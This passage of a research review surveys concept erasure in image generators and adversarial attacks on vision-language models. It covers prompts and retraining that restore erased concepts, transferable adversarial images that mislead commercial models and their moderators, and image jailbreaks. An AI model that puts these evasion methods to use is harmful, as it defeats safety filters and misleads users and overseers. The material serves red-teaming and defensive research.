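The risk on concept-free prompts is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 per cent. The best classifier outputs "yes" for groups B and C, which contain 15 per cent of the concept prompts and 5 per cent of the others. The difference is 10 percentage points, so $d$ is 0.2 and the bound is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 per cent. The true risk on concept prompts is 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 5.5 per cent, which is within the bound.

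The two terms correspond to TEA's two losses. The preservation loss is meant to keep $R_s$ near zero, and the adversarial loss, which uses the discriminator, is meant to shrink $d$.

### Why the bound does not cover attackers

The bound limits an average over a distribution of prompts, but an attacker does not sample from that distribution. In the example, someone who finds the prompts in group C gets the concept 90 per cent of the time, even though the bound of 10.5 per cent still holds. Adversarial prompts are often odd strings that would almost never appear among ordinary concept prompts, and the bound does not limit how often such strings produce the concept.

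The researchers also could not measure the theorem's divergence directly and could only estimate it. They averaged each prompt's vectors into one, trained a linear classifier to separate concept prompts from anchors, and converted its error rate $e$ into an estimated divergence of $2(1-2e)$. TEA lowered this estimate at every layer of the encoder, with the largest drops in the last layers. Concept prompts remained almost perfectly separable from unrelated captions, which is good evidence that training had not simply collapsed all prompts together.

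But a linear classifier gives only a lower limit on the divergence, while the bound requires an upper limit. Suppose each representation is a single number. Half the concept prompts give −1, half give +1, and all the concept-free prompts give 0. The best single cut-off misclassifies a quarter of the prompts, so the estimated divergence is 1. A classifier that measures distance from zero separates the two sets perfectly, so the real divergence is 2. If the generator draws the concept whenever the number is not zero, the risk on concept prompts is 100 per cent, but the linear estimate would have given a ceiling of 50 per cent.

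TEA's training can also miss differences between the vectors, because the discriminator evaluates one token at a time while the generator processes all of them together. The vectors could match token by token and still differ in combination. Farashah and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this adversarial training has an equilibrium at which the divergence is zero. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and does not show that a few seconds of training reach the equilibrium.

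The separability estimate does not reliably predict robustness either. DES, a 2025 method from Jaesin Ahn and Heechul Jung that also retrains the text encoder, reduced the estimate less than TEA did. Yet the two methods resist attack prompts almost equally well on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The evidence for TEA therefore comes from attacks against the complete system.

### From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to newer generators

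Farashah and colleagues tested three published collections of adversarial prompts: MMA, Ring-A-Bell and P4D. They counted an attack as successful if NudeNet, an automatic detector of exposed body parts, flagged the image. The table gives average attack success rates as percentages. Safe-CLIP is an older method. According to Kim and Qi, it fine-tunes CLIP on sets of four items: a safe caption, a safe image and an unsafe counterpart of each.

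| Text encoder | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 92.58 | 42.79 | 66.24 |
| Safe-CLIP | 55.96 | not tested | not tested |
| DES | 1.18 | 24.86 | 31.78 |
| TEA | 1.14 | 7.49 | 24.51 |

DES and TEA have about the same averages on version 1.4, but on version 3.5 more than three times as many attacks succeed against DES as against TEA. Robustness on the old generator therefore did not predict robustness on the new one, even for methods that edit the same kind of component.

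Without a defence, these prompts work less often on version 3.5 than on version 1.4. Fewer than half work on version 3.5, so a low rate with a defence is a smaller achievement on that version. TEA leaves about 1 per cent of the successes seen without a defence on version 1.4 and about 18 per cent on version 3.5. DES leaves about 1 per cent on version 1.4 and about 58 per cent on version 3.5.

TEA's erasure was stronger on version 3.5, but its pictures for ordinary captions matched the text slightly less well than those made with DES and scored worse on the standard measure of image quality (11.0 against 8.9, where lower is better). On version 1.4, TEA was marginally better than DES on both measures.

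Stable Diffusion 3.5 has three text encoders, two from the CLIP family and Google's T5, which was trained only on text. Farashah and colleagues trained all three anew for this test, each against its own discriminator. They therefore carried over the training method from version 1.4 to version 3.5, not an edited encoder.

The researchers also loaded the edited encoders into FLUX.1-dev, a generator from Black Forest Labs, without further training. They could do this because FLUX.1-dev uses one CLIP encoder and one T5 encoder, both with the same architecture as encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The attack success rate fell from 67.90 to 12.20 per cent on MMA and from 58.68 to 13.22 per cent on P4D, but only from 72.15 to 48.10 per cent on Ring-A-Bell.

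They explain the high Ring-A-Bell figure partly by errors in the detector. When they looked at pictures that NudeNet had flagged, they found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. FLUX's sharper, more realistic skin may set the detector off more easily. They then rescored the same pictures with LlavaGuard, a multimodal model trained to judge image safety:

| Attack prompts | Untreated FLUX, NudeNet | TEA, NudeNet | Untreated FLUX, LlavaGuard | TEA, LlavaGuard |
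|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.90 | 12.20 | 11.50 | 0.30 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.15 | 48.10 | 46.84 | 16.46 |
| P4D | 58.68 | 13.22 | 20.66 | 0.83 |

The explanation fits the results on MMA and P4D well, since almost no attacks still succeed there. On Ring-A-Bell, about a third of the attacks that LlavaGuard counted against the untreated model still succeed, so faulty detection cannot be the whole explanation. The rescoring also left out DES, so it is unclear how the two methods would compare under the second judge.

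### HiRM and the encoder left unedited

In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) edit a much smaller part of CLIP. Earlier work had traced visual attributes such as styles and objects to the first block of CLIP's text encoder. Diff-QuickFix uses this finding to edit one matrix in that block without iterative training.

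HiRM changes only the first block of the text encoder but sets its training target at the last. For a prompt that names the concept, training adjusts the first block until the encoder's final vectors approach either random vectors (HiRM-R) or the vectors of something harmless (HiRM-S). The reasoning is that early layers hold features many concepts share, and only the late layers combine them into a particular meaning. An ablation supports this. With the target in the first block, 0.75 per cent of pictures from a set of risky prompts still showed nudity, but pictures for ordinary captions no longer matched their text well (a score of 18.7, down from 31.0). Moving the target to the last block raised the nudity rate to 2.47 per cent but kept the score at 30.1.

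Lee and colleagues then put the edited CLIP encoder into FLUX with no further training. The table below shows the percentage of pictures in which nudity was detected. The Ring-A-Bell figures are averages over three versions of that prompt set. The last two columns use I2P, a collection of real users' prompts that were not written as attacks.

| Encoder | Ring-A-Bell, SD 1.4 | Ring-A-Bell, FLUX | MMA, SD 1.4 | MMA, FLUX | I2P, SD 1.4 | I2P, FLUX |
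|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 93.7 | 87.7 | 67.9 | 25.4 | 17.8 | 4.5 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 5.3 | 57.9 | 21.2 | 12.2 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| HiRM-R | 0.7 | 40.4 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Diff-QuickFix loses most of its effect on FLUX and has almost none on the I2P prompts. Lee and colleagues conclude that HiRM transfers particularly well and that not every CLIP-based method does. The results clearly support the claim about other methods, but the conclusion overstates how well HiRM transfers, since HiRM-R goes from stopping nearly every Ring-A-Bell prompt on version 1.4 to missing two in five on FLUX. HiRM-R was already ahead of Diff-QuickFix on version 1.4, so the ranking of the two methods transferred much better than the size of their effects.

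The design of FLUX may explain this. As Farashah and colleagues describe it, FLUX takes only one summary vector from CLIP and gets its representation of each token in the prompt from T5. HiRM does not edit T5, so most of the information about the prompt reaches the generator through an unedited encoder. TEA edits both encoders. The two studies' results cannot be compared directly, because the unedited FLUX model scores 25.4 per cent on MMA prompts in one and 67.9 per cent in the other.

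An edited encoder transfers better when the new generator depends on the same encoder. Lee and colleagues combined their encoder with a version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had fine-tuned to produce more attractive pictures. Both HiRM-R and Diff-QuickFix still removed the target concept, though the evidence is sample pictures rather than a measured rate.

HiRM can also help when added to another defence. On FLUX, 41.1 per cent of the prompts in one Ring-A-Bell set got past ESD, a method that fine-tunes the generator. Adding HiRM-R cut this to 12.6 per cent. But adding HiRM-R to CA, another generator-based method, slightly raised the share of MMA prompts that got through, from 3.2 to 4.4 per cent.

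### What changed in the newer generators

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, name three obstacles to moving older erasure methods onto newer generators.

The most basic difference is that FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers. In Stable Diffusion, these layers let the text influence the picture, and many methods erase a concept by changing their weights. FLUX joins the text and picture vectors into one sequence and runs attention over all of it, so those methods have no equivalent layer to edit. Fan and colleagues found that they could still suppress a concept by blocking attention to its word, but slight changes to the prompt's wording defeated this.

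Some erasure methods search the encoder's vocabulary for words close in meaning to the target, to decide what else to remove or protect. This works poorly with T5, where the nearest words to "nude" were "lean", "deer" and "girl". T5's output for a prompt is also about 18 times larger than CLIP's, which makes any search over prompts much slower. T5 is therefore a problem for methods that compare single words, but less of one for TEA, which compares whole prompts in context and successfully retrained T5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

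Video adds a difficulty, because a concept missing from the first frame can appear later. The researchers took videos from Open-Sora, an open video model, that were clean for the first tenth of their length, and counted how many later showed the erased concept. When they trained the model to erase only in the first frame, nudity appeared later in 23.6 per cent of these videos. Their full method, which also trains on later frames, reduced this to 7.2 per cent. The first-frame version produced more clean openings than either of the two rival methods tested, so checking only the opening frames would have ranked it above both.

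EraseAnything++ changes the generator through small additions to the layers that take in the text. It has the lowest attack success rate on only one of the four benchmarks used for FLUX, at 68.8 per cent, although Fan and colleagues write that it has the lowest on all four. On Ring-A-Bell, its rate is 22.9 per cent, compared with 11.0 per cent for one version of ESD.

Results on FLUX also disagree between studies. Lee and colleagues found that CA let through about 10 per cent of Ring-A-Bell prompts and ESD about 36 per cent. Fan and colleagues found the reverse order, with 27.5 per cent for CA and 11.0 and 18.3 per cent for two versions of ESD. Both groups had to adapt the methods to FLUX, which they were not designed for, and the adaptation may matter as much as the method.

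Most erasure methods have no results on newer generators. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list 23 methods. For 16 of them, the original researchers neither tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX nor published code to adapt it to those models.

### Indirect prompts and related concepts

A prompt can call up a concept without naming it. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that has unlearned horses but draws one when the prompt mentions a jockey at a racetrack. An edit that blocks such prompts has to affect much more than the word "horse", so it may also make the model worse at drawing donkeys and zebras.

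They prove that this conflict is unavoidable under certain assumptions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest chance that any prompt at all brings the concept back. This is the worst-case guarantee that TEA's bound does not give. Let $\kappa$ be the share of the concept's region in the generator's internal activations that overlaps with other concepts, and let $\gamma$ be a limit on how far the edit shifts activations for those other concepts on average. Then

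$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $L$ measures how quickly the content of the picture can change as activations change. With $L=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, an overlap of 0.8 forces a shift of at least 0.38, while an overlap of 0.2 forces only 0.095. The proof assumes that $L$ is finite and that erasing a concept must move its activations by some minimum distance.

Wang and colleagues compared thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and none combined strong erasure with good preservation of related concepts. With STEREO, the most thorough, indirect prompts recovered the erased concept only 3.5 per cent of the time, but it scored 18 out of 100 for preserving related concepts. SEOT scored 85 for preservation, but indirect prompts recovered the concept 24.5 per cent of the time. STEREO's damage grew with overlap, as the theory predicts. Its preservation score was 32 when it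 erased castles, which had an estimated overlap of 0.27, and 2 when it erased dogs, at 0.89. Even 32 is poor for a concept with so little overlap, so something besides overlap must also be lowering the score.

In SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, the CLIP text vectors already overlapped for nine of the ten concepts tested. In FLUX, the T5 text vectors showed no measurable overlap for any of the five concepts tested, yet erasing a concept still selectively damaged its neighbours. The overlap can therefore arise inside the generator, where a better-organised text encoder would not remove it.

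TEA shows a mild form of the same trade-off. Farashah and colleagues removed one, five or ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked whether a face-recognition model could still identify 100 others in the generated pictures. It identified them in 89.7 per cent of pictures after one removal, about the same as with the original model, and in 82.6 per cent after ten.

The celebrity test also shows that results on ordinary prompts can overstate how well a method erases a concept. With ten people removed, GLoCE, which adds small modules to the generator, left only 5.2 per cent of their pictures recognisable, but a white-box attack recovered the identity in 38 per cent of attempts. The attack succeeded in 4 per cent of attempts against TEA and 6 per cent against DES, a difference of one picture out of the 50 tested per method.

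### Other inputs and relearning

The text encoder controls only one of the generator's inputs. Another is the starting noise, and Li and colleagues showed that changing it while keeping the prompt fixed can bring back erased concepts. This worked against the eight existing erasure methods they tested. A defence that makes every prompt harmless may still fail against this attack, because the generator can still draw the concept.

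Someone who has the model's weights can also retrain it. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompt attacks built for Stable Diffusion work poorly on FLUX, but that light retraining restores concepts erased from it. The low success rates of older prompt collections on FLUX are therefore weak evidence that a concept has been removed. Li and colleagues also cite work in which an erased concept returned after fine-tuning on unrelated data, so an ordinary user might restore one by accident.

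Farashah and colleagues do not test relearning, so TEA's resistance to it is unknown. That resistance matters little for openly released weights, since anyone can put the original text encoder back and the frozen generator will respond as it did before. Encoder edits make more sense where a company runs the model itself and users can only send prompts. Lee and colleagues intend HiRM for that kind of deployment.

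## Adversarial images made on open encoders and tested on commercial models

LLaVA and Stable Diffusion contain the CLIP encoders that researchers attack or edit, but ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may not. To succeed against these commercial models, an attack made on CLIP has to work on an encoder that the attacker has never seen. Since 2025, several groups have measured how often such attacks succeed, mostly by altering a photograph slightly and checking whether a commercial model describes a different scene.

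### The objective, and why several encoders help

The attacker starts with a source image $I$, such as a photograph of a butterfly, and a target image $I^*$, such as a man asleep among cats. The aim is a perturbation $\delta$ that moves the butterfly picture's vector towards the vector of the cat picture, without changing any colour value by more than the budget $\varepsilon$. With $M$ surrogate encoders $f_1,\dots,f_M$, the general objective is

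$$\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\cos\big(f_m(I+\delta),\,f_m(I^*)\big)$$

Suppose an attacker can make one of two changes to an image within the perturbation budget. Adding faint cat-like outlines would raise the similarity by 0.1 in each of three encoders. Adding a pattern that exploits a quirk of the first encoder would raise it by 0.2 there and not at all in the other two. An attacker who has only the first encoder would choose the pattern. Averaged over all three encoders, the pattern raises the similarity by only 0.067, so an attacker who uses the average would choose the outlines. A fourth encoder would probably respond to the outlines too, but there is no particular reason to expect it to share the quirk.

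Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, gave much the same reason for using three CLIP models in their method, M-Attack. M-Attack's success fell by about 40 per cent without the group of encoders. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, also found that using several surrogates helped a later method, O-Attack. Its average success on six commercial models rose from 60.0 per cent with one CLIP surrogate to 81.4 per cent with three, but a fourth added less than one percentage point.

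Agreement among CLIP models is weaker evidence of a shared feature than agreement among unrelated encoders would be. Two of the three surrogates in both studies come from OpenAI's original release, and all three learned by matching images to captions, so they could be agreeing on a quirk of CLIP models. The small gain from adding a fourth CLIP model fits that possibility, though success was already high with three, which left less room for improvement.

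An attack that scores well on the surrogate encoders won't necessarily transfer to commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues compared several variants of their attack, and the one whose images came closest to the target on the surrogates succeeded least often on the commercial models.

### Comparing two encoders' representations

Researchers can also look for shared features in the encoders' representations. The individual numbers in two encoders' vectors may not correspond, so centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities each encoder produces among the same set of images.

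Put $n$ images through both encoders, subtract each encoder's average vector, and stack the results as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. Linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number comes out if one makes, for each encoder, a table of the dot products between every pair of images, and then takes the cosine similarity of the two tables. A CKA of 1 means that the arrangements match apart from rotation, reflection and overall scale.

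Here are four made-up encoders and four images:

| Encoder | dog | wolf | car | lorry | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, −3) | (0, −3) | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

B uses two numbers per image and a larger scale, but it separates animals from vehicles exactly as A does. C places the dog and the lorry as A does and puts the other two images in the middle. D groups the dog with the car, so its arrangement has nothing in common with A's.

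Nie and colleagues ran 1,000 photographs through two CLIP encoders, which served as surrogates, and through the image encoders of two open multimodal targets, LLaVA v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. They compared the resulting vectors using centered kernel alignment (CKA). Surrogate and target were similar across several late layers, and the similarity did not peak at the last one. This supports the idea that these models share high-level features. The same comparison can't be made for GPT-5.4 or Claude, because CKA requires the target's internal vectors, which aren't public.

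The researchers also warn that a high CKA does not by itself show that an attack will transfer. One reason is that they compute CKA on ordinary photographs, and two encoders can represent those similarly but respond differently to a perturbation. The hardened FARE encoder is probably an example, since its vectors stay close to CLIP's but adversarial images made against CLIP barely affect it.

Encoders can also arrange pictures similarly while relying on different parts of each one. Zhang, Bai and colleagues selected the 20 per cent of patches that each model weighted most heavily, then divided the number that two models shared by the number that either had selected. For SigLIP and the larger of their two CLIP encoders, the overlap was 0.156. Two random selections would score about 0.11, because they would share 4 per cent of the patches and together cover 36 per cent. The overlap between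 that CLIP encoder and LLaVA-1.5 was 0.112, no better than chance, even though LLaVA-1.5 contains a CLIP encoder of the same type. The patches that matter to an encoder on its own therefore poorly predict which ones a language model uses when it writes a description.

### What counts as a success

In most of these studies, the commercial model captions the altured image and the target image separately. A second language model, the judge, rates the captions' similarity from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if the rating passes a threshold. Li, Zhao and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3, and Nie and colleagues set it at 0.5. On the scale Nie and colleagues print, 0.3 to 0.5 means the captions share only a general theme, and 0.5 to 0.7 means they describe the same subject with a different perspective or missing details.

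The choice of threshold can completely change a result. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) rescored one set of attacks at four thresholds. The attacks used a version of the paper's method, VISTA, that also queries the target model while preparing the image. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Target | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97 | 69 | 45 | 28 |
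| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85 | 59 | 40 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70 | 31 | 11 | 7 |

The lower threshold, 0.3, is only slightly more lenient than human judgment. Three annotators judged whether 300 descriptions matched the intended target, without seeing the judge's verdicts. By majority vote they accepted 77.7 per cent, while the judge accepted 79.3 per cent, and the two agreed on 93.7 per cent of cases.

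A description can score well on similarity to the target, and so count as a "match", while still containing much of the original picture. Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a motorboat towards one of sheep in a field, and several models described sheep looking out of a truck or trailer, in some cases with a Yamaha logo on it.

Keyword matching is stricter about detail than caption similarity. Li, Zhao and colleagues labelled each target image by hand with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and had GPT-4o check which of them a description contained or implied. When GPT-4o described M-Attack's images, 82 per cent of the descriptions matched at least one keyword, 54 per cent matched more than half and 13 per cent matched all. The same attack scored 95 per cent by caption similarity.

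The two measures can rank attacks differently. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that VISTA beats M-Attack on GPT-5 by 97 to 96 per cent on caption similarity, but M-Attack led by 63 to 39 per cent when they required two of three keywords.

### Has M-Attack stopped working?

M-Attack's first results, in March 2025, were a large improvement on earlier attacks. A 2023 method that also used CLIP as its surrogate reached at most 2 per cent on GPT-4o in the same tests. The next table compares M-Attack's first results with two later tests of it. All three tests used a budget of 16/255.

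| Test | Target | Image pairs | Threshold | M-Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhao and colleagues, March 2025 | GPT-4o | 100 | 0.3 | 95% |
| | GPT-4.5 | | | 95% |
| | o1 | | | 94% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | | | 78% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | | 37% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | | | 29% |
| Nie and colleagues, September 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 29.1% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | | | 38.2% |
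| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | | 42.8% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026 | GPT-5 | 100 | 0.3 | 96% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | | | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | | 9% |

The success rate against OpenAI's models falls from 95 per cent at the top of the table to 29 per cent in the middle. Both tests used the same three CLIP models as surrogates and took their source photographs from the same competition dataset. But the later test used a higher threshold, a sample ten times larger and new targets, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the models became much harder to fool.

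Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found no decline on GPT-5 at the old threshold. If M-Attack's similarity scores on GPT-5 were spread like VISTA's, raising the threshold to 0.5 would cut its success rate from 96 per cent to about 68. This rough estimate suggests that the threshold explains a good part of the apparent fall, but it leaves a gap of almost 40 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The newer model may be harder to fool, or the difference may come from the images or from how each group ran the attack. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's results list M-Attack's surrogates only as an "ensemble", so they may not have used the same three encoders.

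The two 2026 studies report conflicting results for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used a threshold of 0.3, against 0.5 in the other study, and should have found the higher rate because any image that passes 0.5 also passes 0.3. They found 9 per cent, while the other study found 42.8 per cent. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since the 95 per cent confidence interval around their figure runs from 4.8 to 16.2 per cent. The results for FOA-Attack, another method from 2025, also conflict, with 20 per cent in one study and 50.2 per cent in the other.

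Claude's resistance was the most striking exception in the original results. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy still find this exception, but Nie and colleagues find Claude Sonnet 4.6 easier to fool than GPT-5.4. Neither result is a safe basis for judging Claude's robustness until someone reruns both set-ups on the same images.

Some evidence suggests that newer models resist older attacks. AnyAttack, which preceded M-Attack, scored 42 per cent on GPT-4o in tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues, but 5 per cent on GPT-5 in tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy that used the same threshold and number of images. M-Attack scored about the same on both models, so whatever changed between them did not stop every attack made on CLIP.

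### Better attacks with the same surrogates

Within one study, the comparison between attacks is much cleaner. Nie and colleagues tested M-Attack, FOA-Attack and their own O-Attack on ten commercial models, with the same three CLIP surrogates for all three methods. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Target | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 35.0 | 77.2 |
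| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2 | 48.3 | 80.9 |
| Grok | 37.6 | 50.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 83.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5 | 52.2 | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9 | 37.6 | 64.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2 | 58.1 | 84.7 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1 | 40.6 | 62.3 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 17.0 | 26.5 | 70.6 |
| Average | 36.2 | 44.0 | 77.1 |

(The paper's main results call the xAI model Grok 4.3, while its list of model identifiers has Grok 4.1 Fast.)

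Since the surrogates and targets stayed the same, the rise from 36 to 77 per cent must come from how O-Attack uses the surrogates. A low transfer rate is therefore a lower limit on what a surrogate makes possible, and a better method can raise it. Anyone who had tested only M-Attack might have concluded that CLIP was a mediocre surrogate for these systems, or that Step 3.7 Flash was fairly safe. The limit may rise again, as *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which appeared in October, reports consistent gains over earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models.

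The success rates also depend on a fairly large perturbation. On six of the models, halving the perturbation limit to 8/255 cut O-Attack's average success rate from 81.4 to 47.7 per cent and M-Attack's from 39.7 to 12.2 per cent. The drop varied widely between models. O-Attack's success rate fell from 79.7 to 25 per cent on Kimi K2.5 and from 77.2 to 52 per cent on GPT-5.4.

### When the target's encoder is not CLIP

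If transfer depends on shared features, it should weaken as the target's encoder becomes less like the surrogate. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports the largest drop of this kind. Qian and Kang altered product photographs so that a shopping agent told to buy the cheapest item would choose an expensive one. The attack succeeded in 82 per cent of cases with a CLIP encoder, 52 per cent with EVA-CLIP, 45 per cent with SigLIP and 39 per cent with InternViT, the encoder of the InternVL models.

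Qian and Kang call this probe preliminary. The 82 per cent for CLIP equals their white-box result on the main agent, whose model was one of the two they used to make the images, so some of the drop may come from losing access to the target's gradients, which would happen with any unfamiliar model. The success rate also fell on EVA-CLIP and SigLIP even though they are contrastive encoders like CLIP, so a shared training method is not enough to preserve it.

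Zhang, Bai and colleagues provide a better-controlled comparison. They made images on a single CLIP encoder and tested them on several open models, counting any wrong description as a success. Their method succeeded in 55.4 per cent of cases on LLaVA, which contains a CLIP encoder, compared with 41.2 per cent on InternVL3 and 39.0 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL. An older attack succeeded less often but showed the same pattern, at 46.0, 31.6 and 31.4 per cent. Both attacks therefore lost between a quarter and a third of their successes when the encoder family changed. The three systems also use different language models, but the earlier experiments on LLaVA suggest that the encoder matters more.

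The encoder's family name is only a rough guide to how well an attack transfers, though. Nie and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, whose encoders both descend from SigLIP. M-Attack succeeded in 57.8 per cent of cases on Qwen3-VL but only 26.6 per cent on Gemma 3, a wider gap than the one between Qwen3-VL and LLaVA v1.6, where it succeeded in 73.9 per cent. O-Attack, a stronger attack, narrowed all the gaps but did not close them, with success rates of 88.3 per cent on Qwen3-VL, 71.4 per cent on Gemma 3 and 95.5 per cent on LLaVA v1.6.

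A high success rate therefore doesn't show that a commercial model contains a CLIP encoder. O-Attack does better on Qwen3-VL than on any of the ten commercial systems.

### Easier and harder goals

An attack succeeds more often when any wrong description counts than when the model must describe a scene the attacker chose. Zhang, Bai and colleagues counted any wrong description and, using three CLIP surrogates and a perturbation budget of 8/255, reached success rates of 80.0 per cent on GPT-4o, 66.8 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7 per cent on GPT-5.4. At the same budget, O-Attack produced the chosen scene on GPT-5.4 in 52 per cent of cases. The two studies used different pictures and judges, so the size of the gap between the criteria is uncertain.

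The results of Nie and colleagues show the same difference. Six commercial models answered ordinary questions about clean images with 60.7 per cent accuracy. M-Attack lowered this to 29.3 per cent and O-Attack to 16.1 per cent. M-Attack halved the models' accuracy even though it produced the chosen scene in only about 40 per cent of its caption tests on six commercial models. An attack can make a model's answers less accurate without producing the target scene, and a success rate based on that scene doesn't count this damage.

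Making a model give one specific answer is much harder. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) looks at whether teachers could stop students cheating with AI by altering the images in exercises so that models give a designated answer. Across GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano and three sizes of GPT-4.1, the best average success rate was 8.7 per cent. The Nano models gave the designated answer more often than the larger models in their families, so a test on only the cheapest version would have overstated the risk to the others.

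Qian and Kang's shopping attack falls in between. Images made on two open multimodal models led GPT-4o to choose the expensive item in 41 per cent of cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 39 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 35 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for each model on clean images. With only one surrogate, the rates were 13, 11 and 9 per cent. The task was much simpler than shopping on a live website, because the agent made a single choice between two products from a screenshot whose layout the attacker knew.

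None of these goals requires the model to break a rule. The model only has to describe what its encoder passes on, whereas an image jailbreak must also overcome the model's refusal training.

### Reasoning, moderation and the versions tested

Most of the evidence suggests that longer reasoning does not help a model notice that something is wrong with an image. M-Attack did about as well on the reasoning model o1 as on GPT-4o, and it fooled Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 35 per cent of cases with extended thinking and 37 per cent without. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because reasoning happens only in text, after the image has passed through vision components that reasoning and non-reasoning models share. Nie and colleagues found that O-Attack's success on GPT-5.5 rose slightly, from 64 per cent with no reasoning to 70 per cent with high effort.

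They also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as moderators by asking whether a picture contained a given kind of unsafe content, such as violence. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3 per cent of the unsafe pictures before O-Attack altered them and 9.1 per cent afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7 to 1.0 per cent. A wrong description is itself a safety failure here, because people can still see the unsafe content in the altered pictures.

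These are the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the experiments described here. None of the experiments gives a rate for a model released since September 2026. Nie and colleagues caution against treating a result on one version as a measurement of another in the same family, and the unexplained gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 supports their caution.

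## Why image jailbreaks mostly fail to transfer

An image jailbreak is an image designed to make a model give harmful help that it was trained to refuse. Researchers with a model's weights can find one for that model quite easily. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether these images also work on other models and found that they almost never do.

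### Tests on more than 40 open models

Most of the models came from Prismatic, a suite that pairs a few image encoders with a few language models in many combinations, which let Schaeffer and colleagues change one part of a model while keeping another fixed. The encoders were CLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP together with DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions. The language models had between 2 and 13 billion parameters. The researchers also built 18 more models to include newer language models.

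Each image had to work for many different harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful the answers were and how much they would help someone with bad intentions, and the researchers converted its ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. A nonsensical answer scores low on this scale even if it isn't a refusal. The researchers also tried two automatic classifiers, but dropped them because their results often differed from the researchers' own judgments.

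Each of the first jailbreak images was made on a single model, and 30 models were used in turn. Every image jailbroke the model it was made on, and none transferred to any other model. This held whether or not the two models shared an image encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had gone through safety training.

They then made images using three groups of eight models each. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, including on requests not used to make it, but failed on every model outside the group. Adding surrogates didn't help here, although it had helped the scene-substituting attacks on commercial models. Jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

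Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may give the search too many options. The number of possible images at the size they used has nearly two million digits, while the number of possible short text suffixes has about a hundred digits. The search may therefore find an image that exploits quirks specific to each of the eight models, and it need not find a weakness that a ninth model would share.

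The finding about shared encoders seems to conflict with the earlier experiments on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, where images made on one model ruined the other's captions. The attacks' different goals may explain this. When two models share an encoder, an altered image gives both the same wrong patch vectors, which is enough to spoil a caption. A jailbreak needs vectors that still push a particular language model towards compliance after that model's projector has converted them, and the second model has a different projector. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of results, since neither study tested transfer for both goals.

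### Near-copies of the target

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions under which the jailbreaks would transfer. They took four models that had started from identical weights in the CLIP encoder, the language model and the randomly initialised projector. One had trained on a standard set of image instructions, and the other three on that set plus one or two more sets. An image made on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent on the first model.

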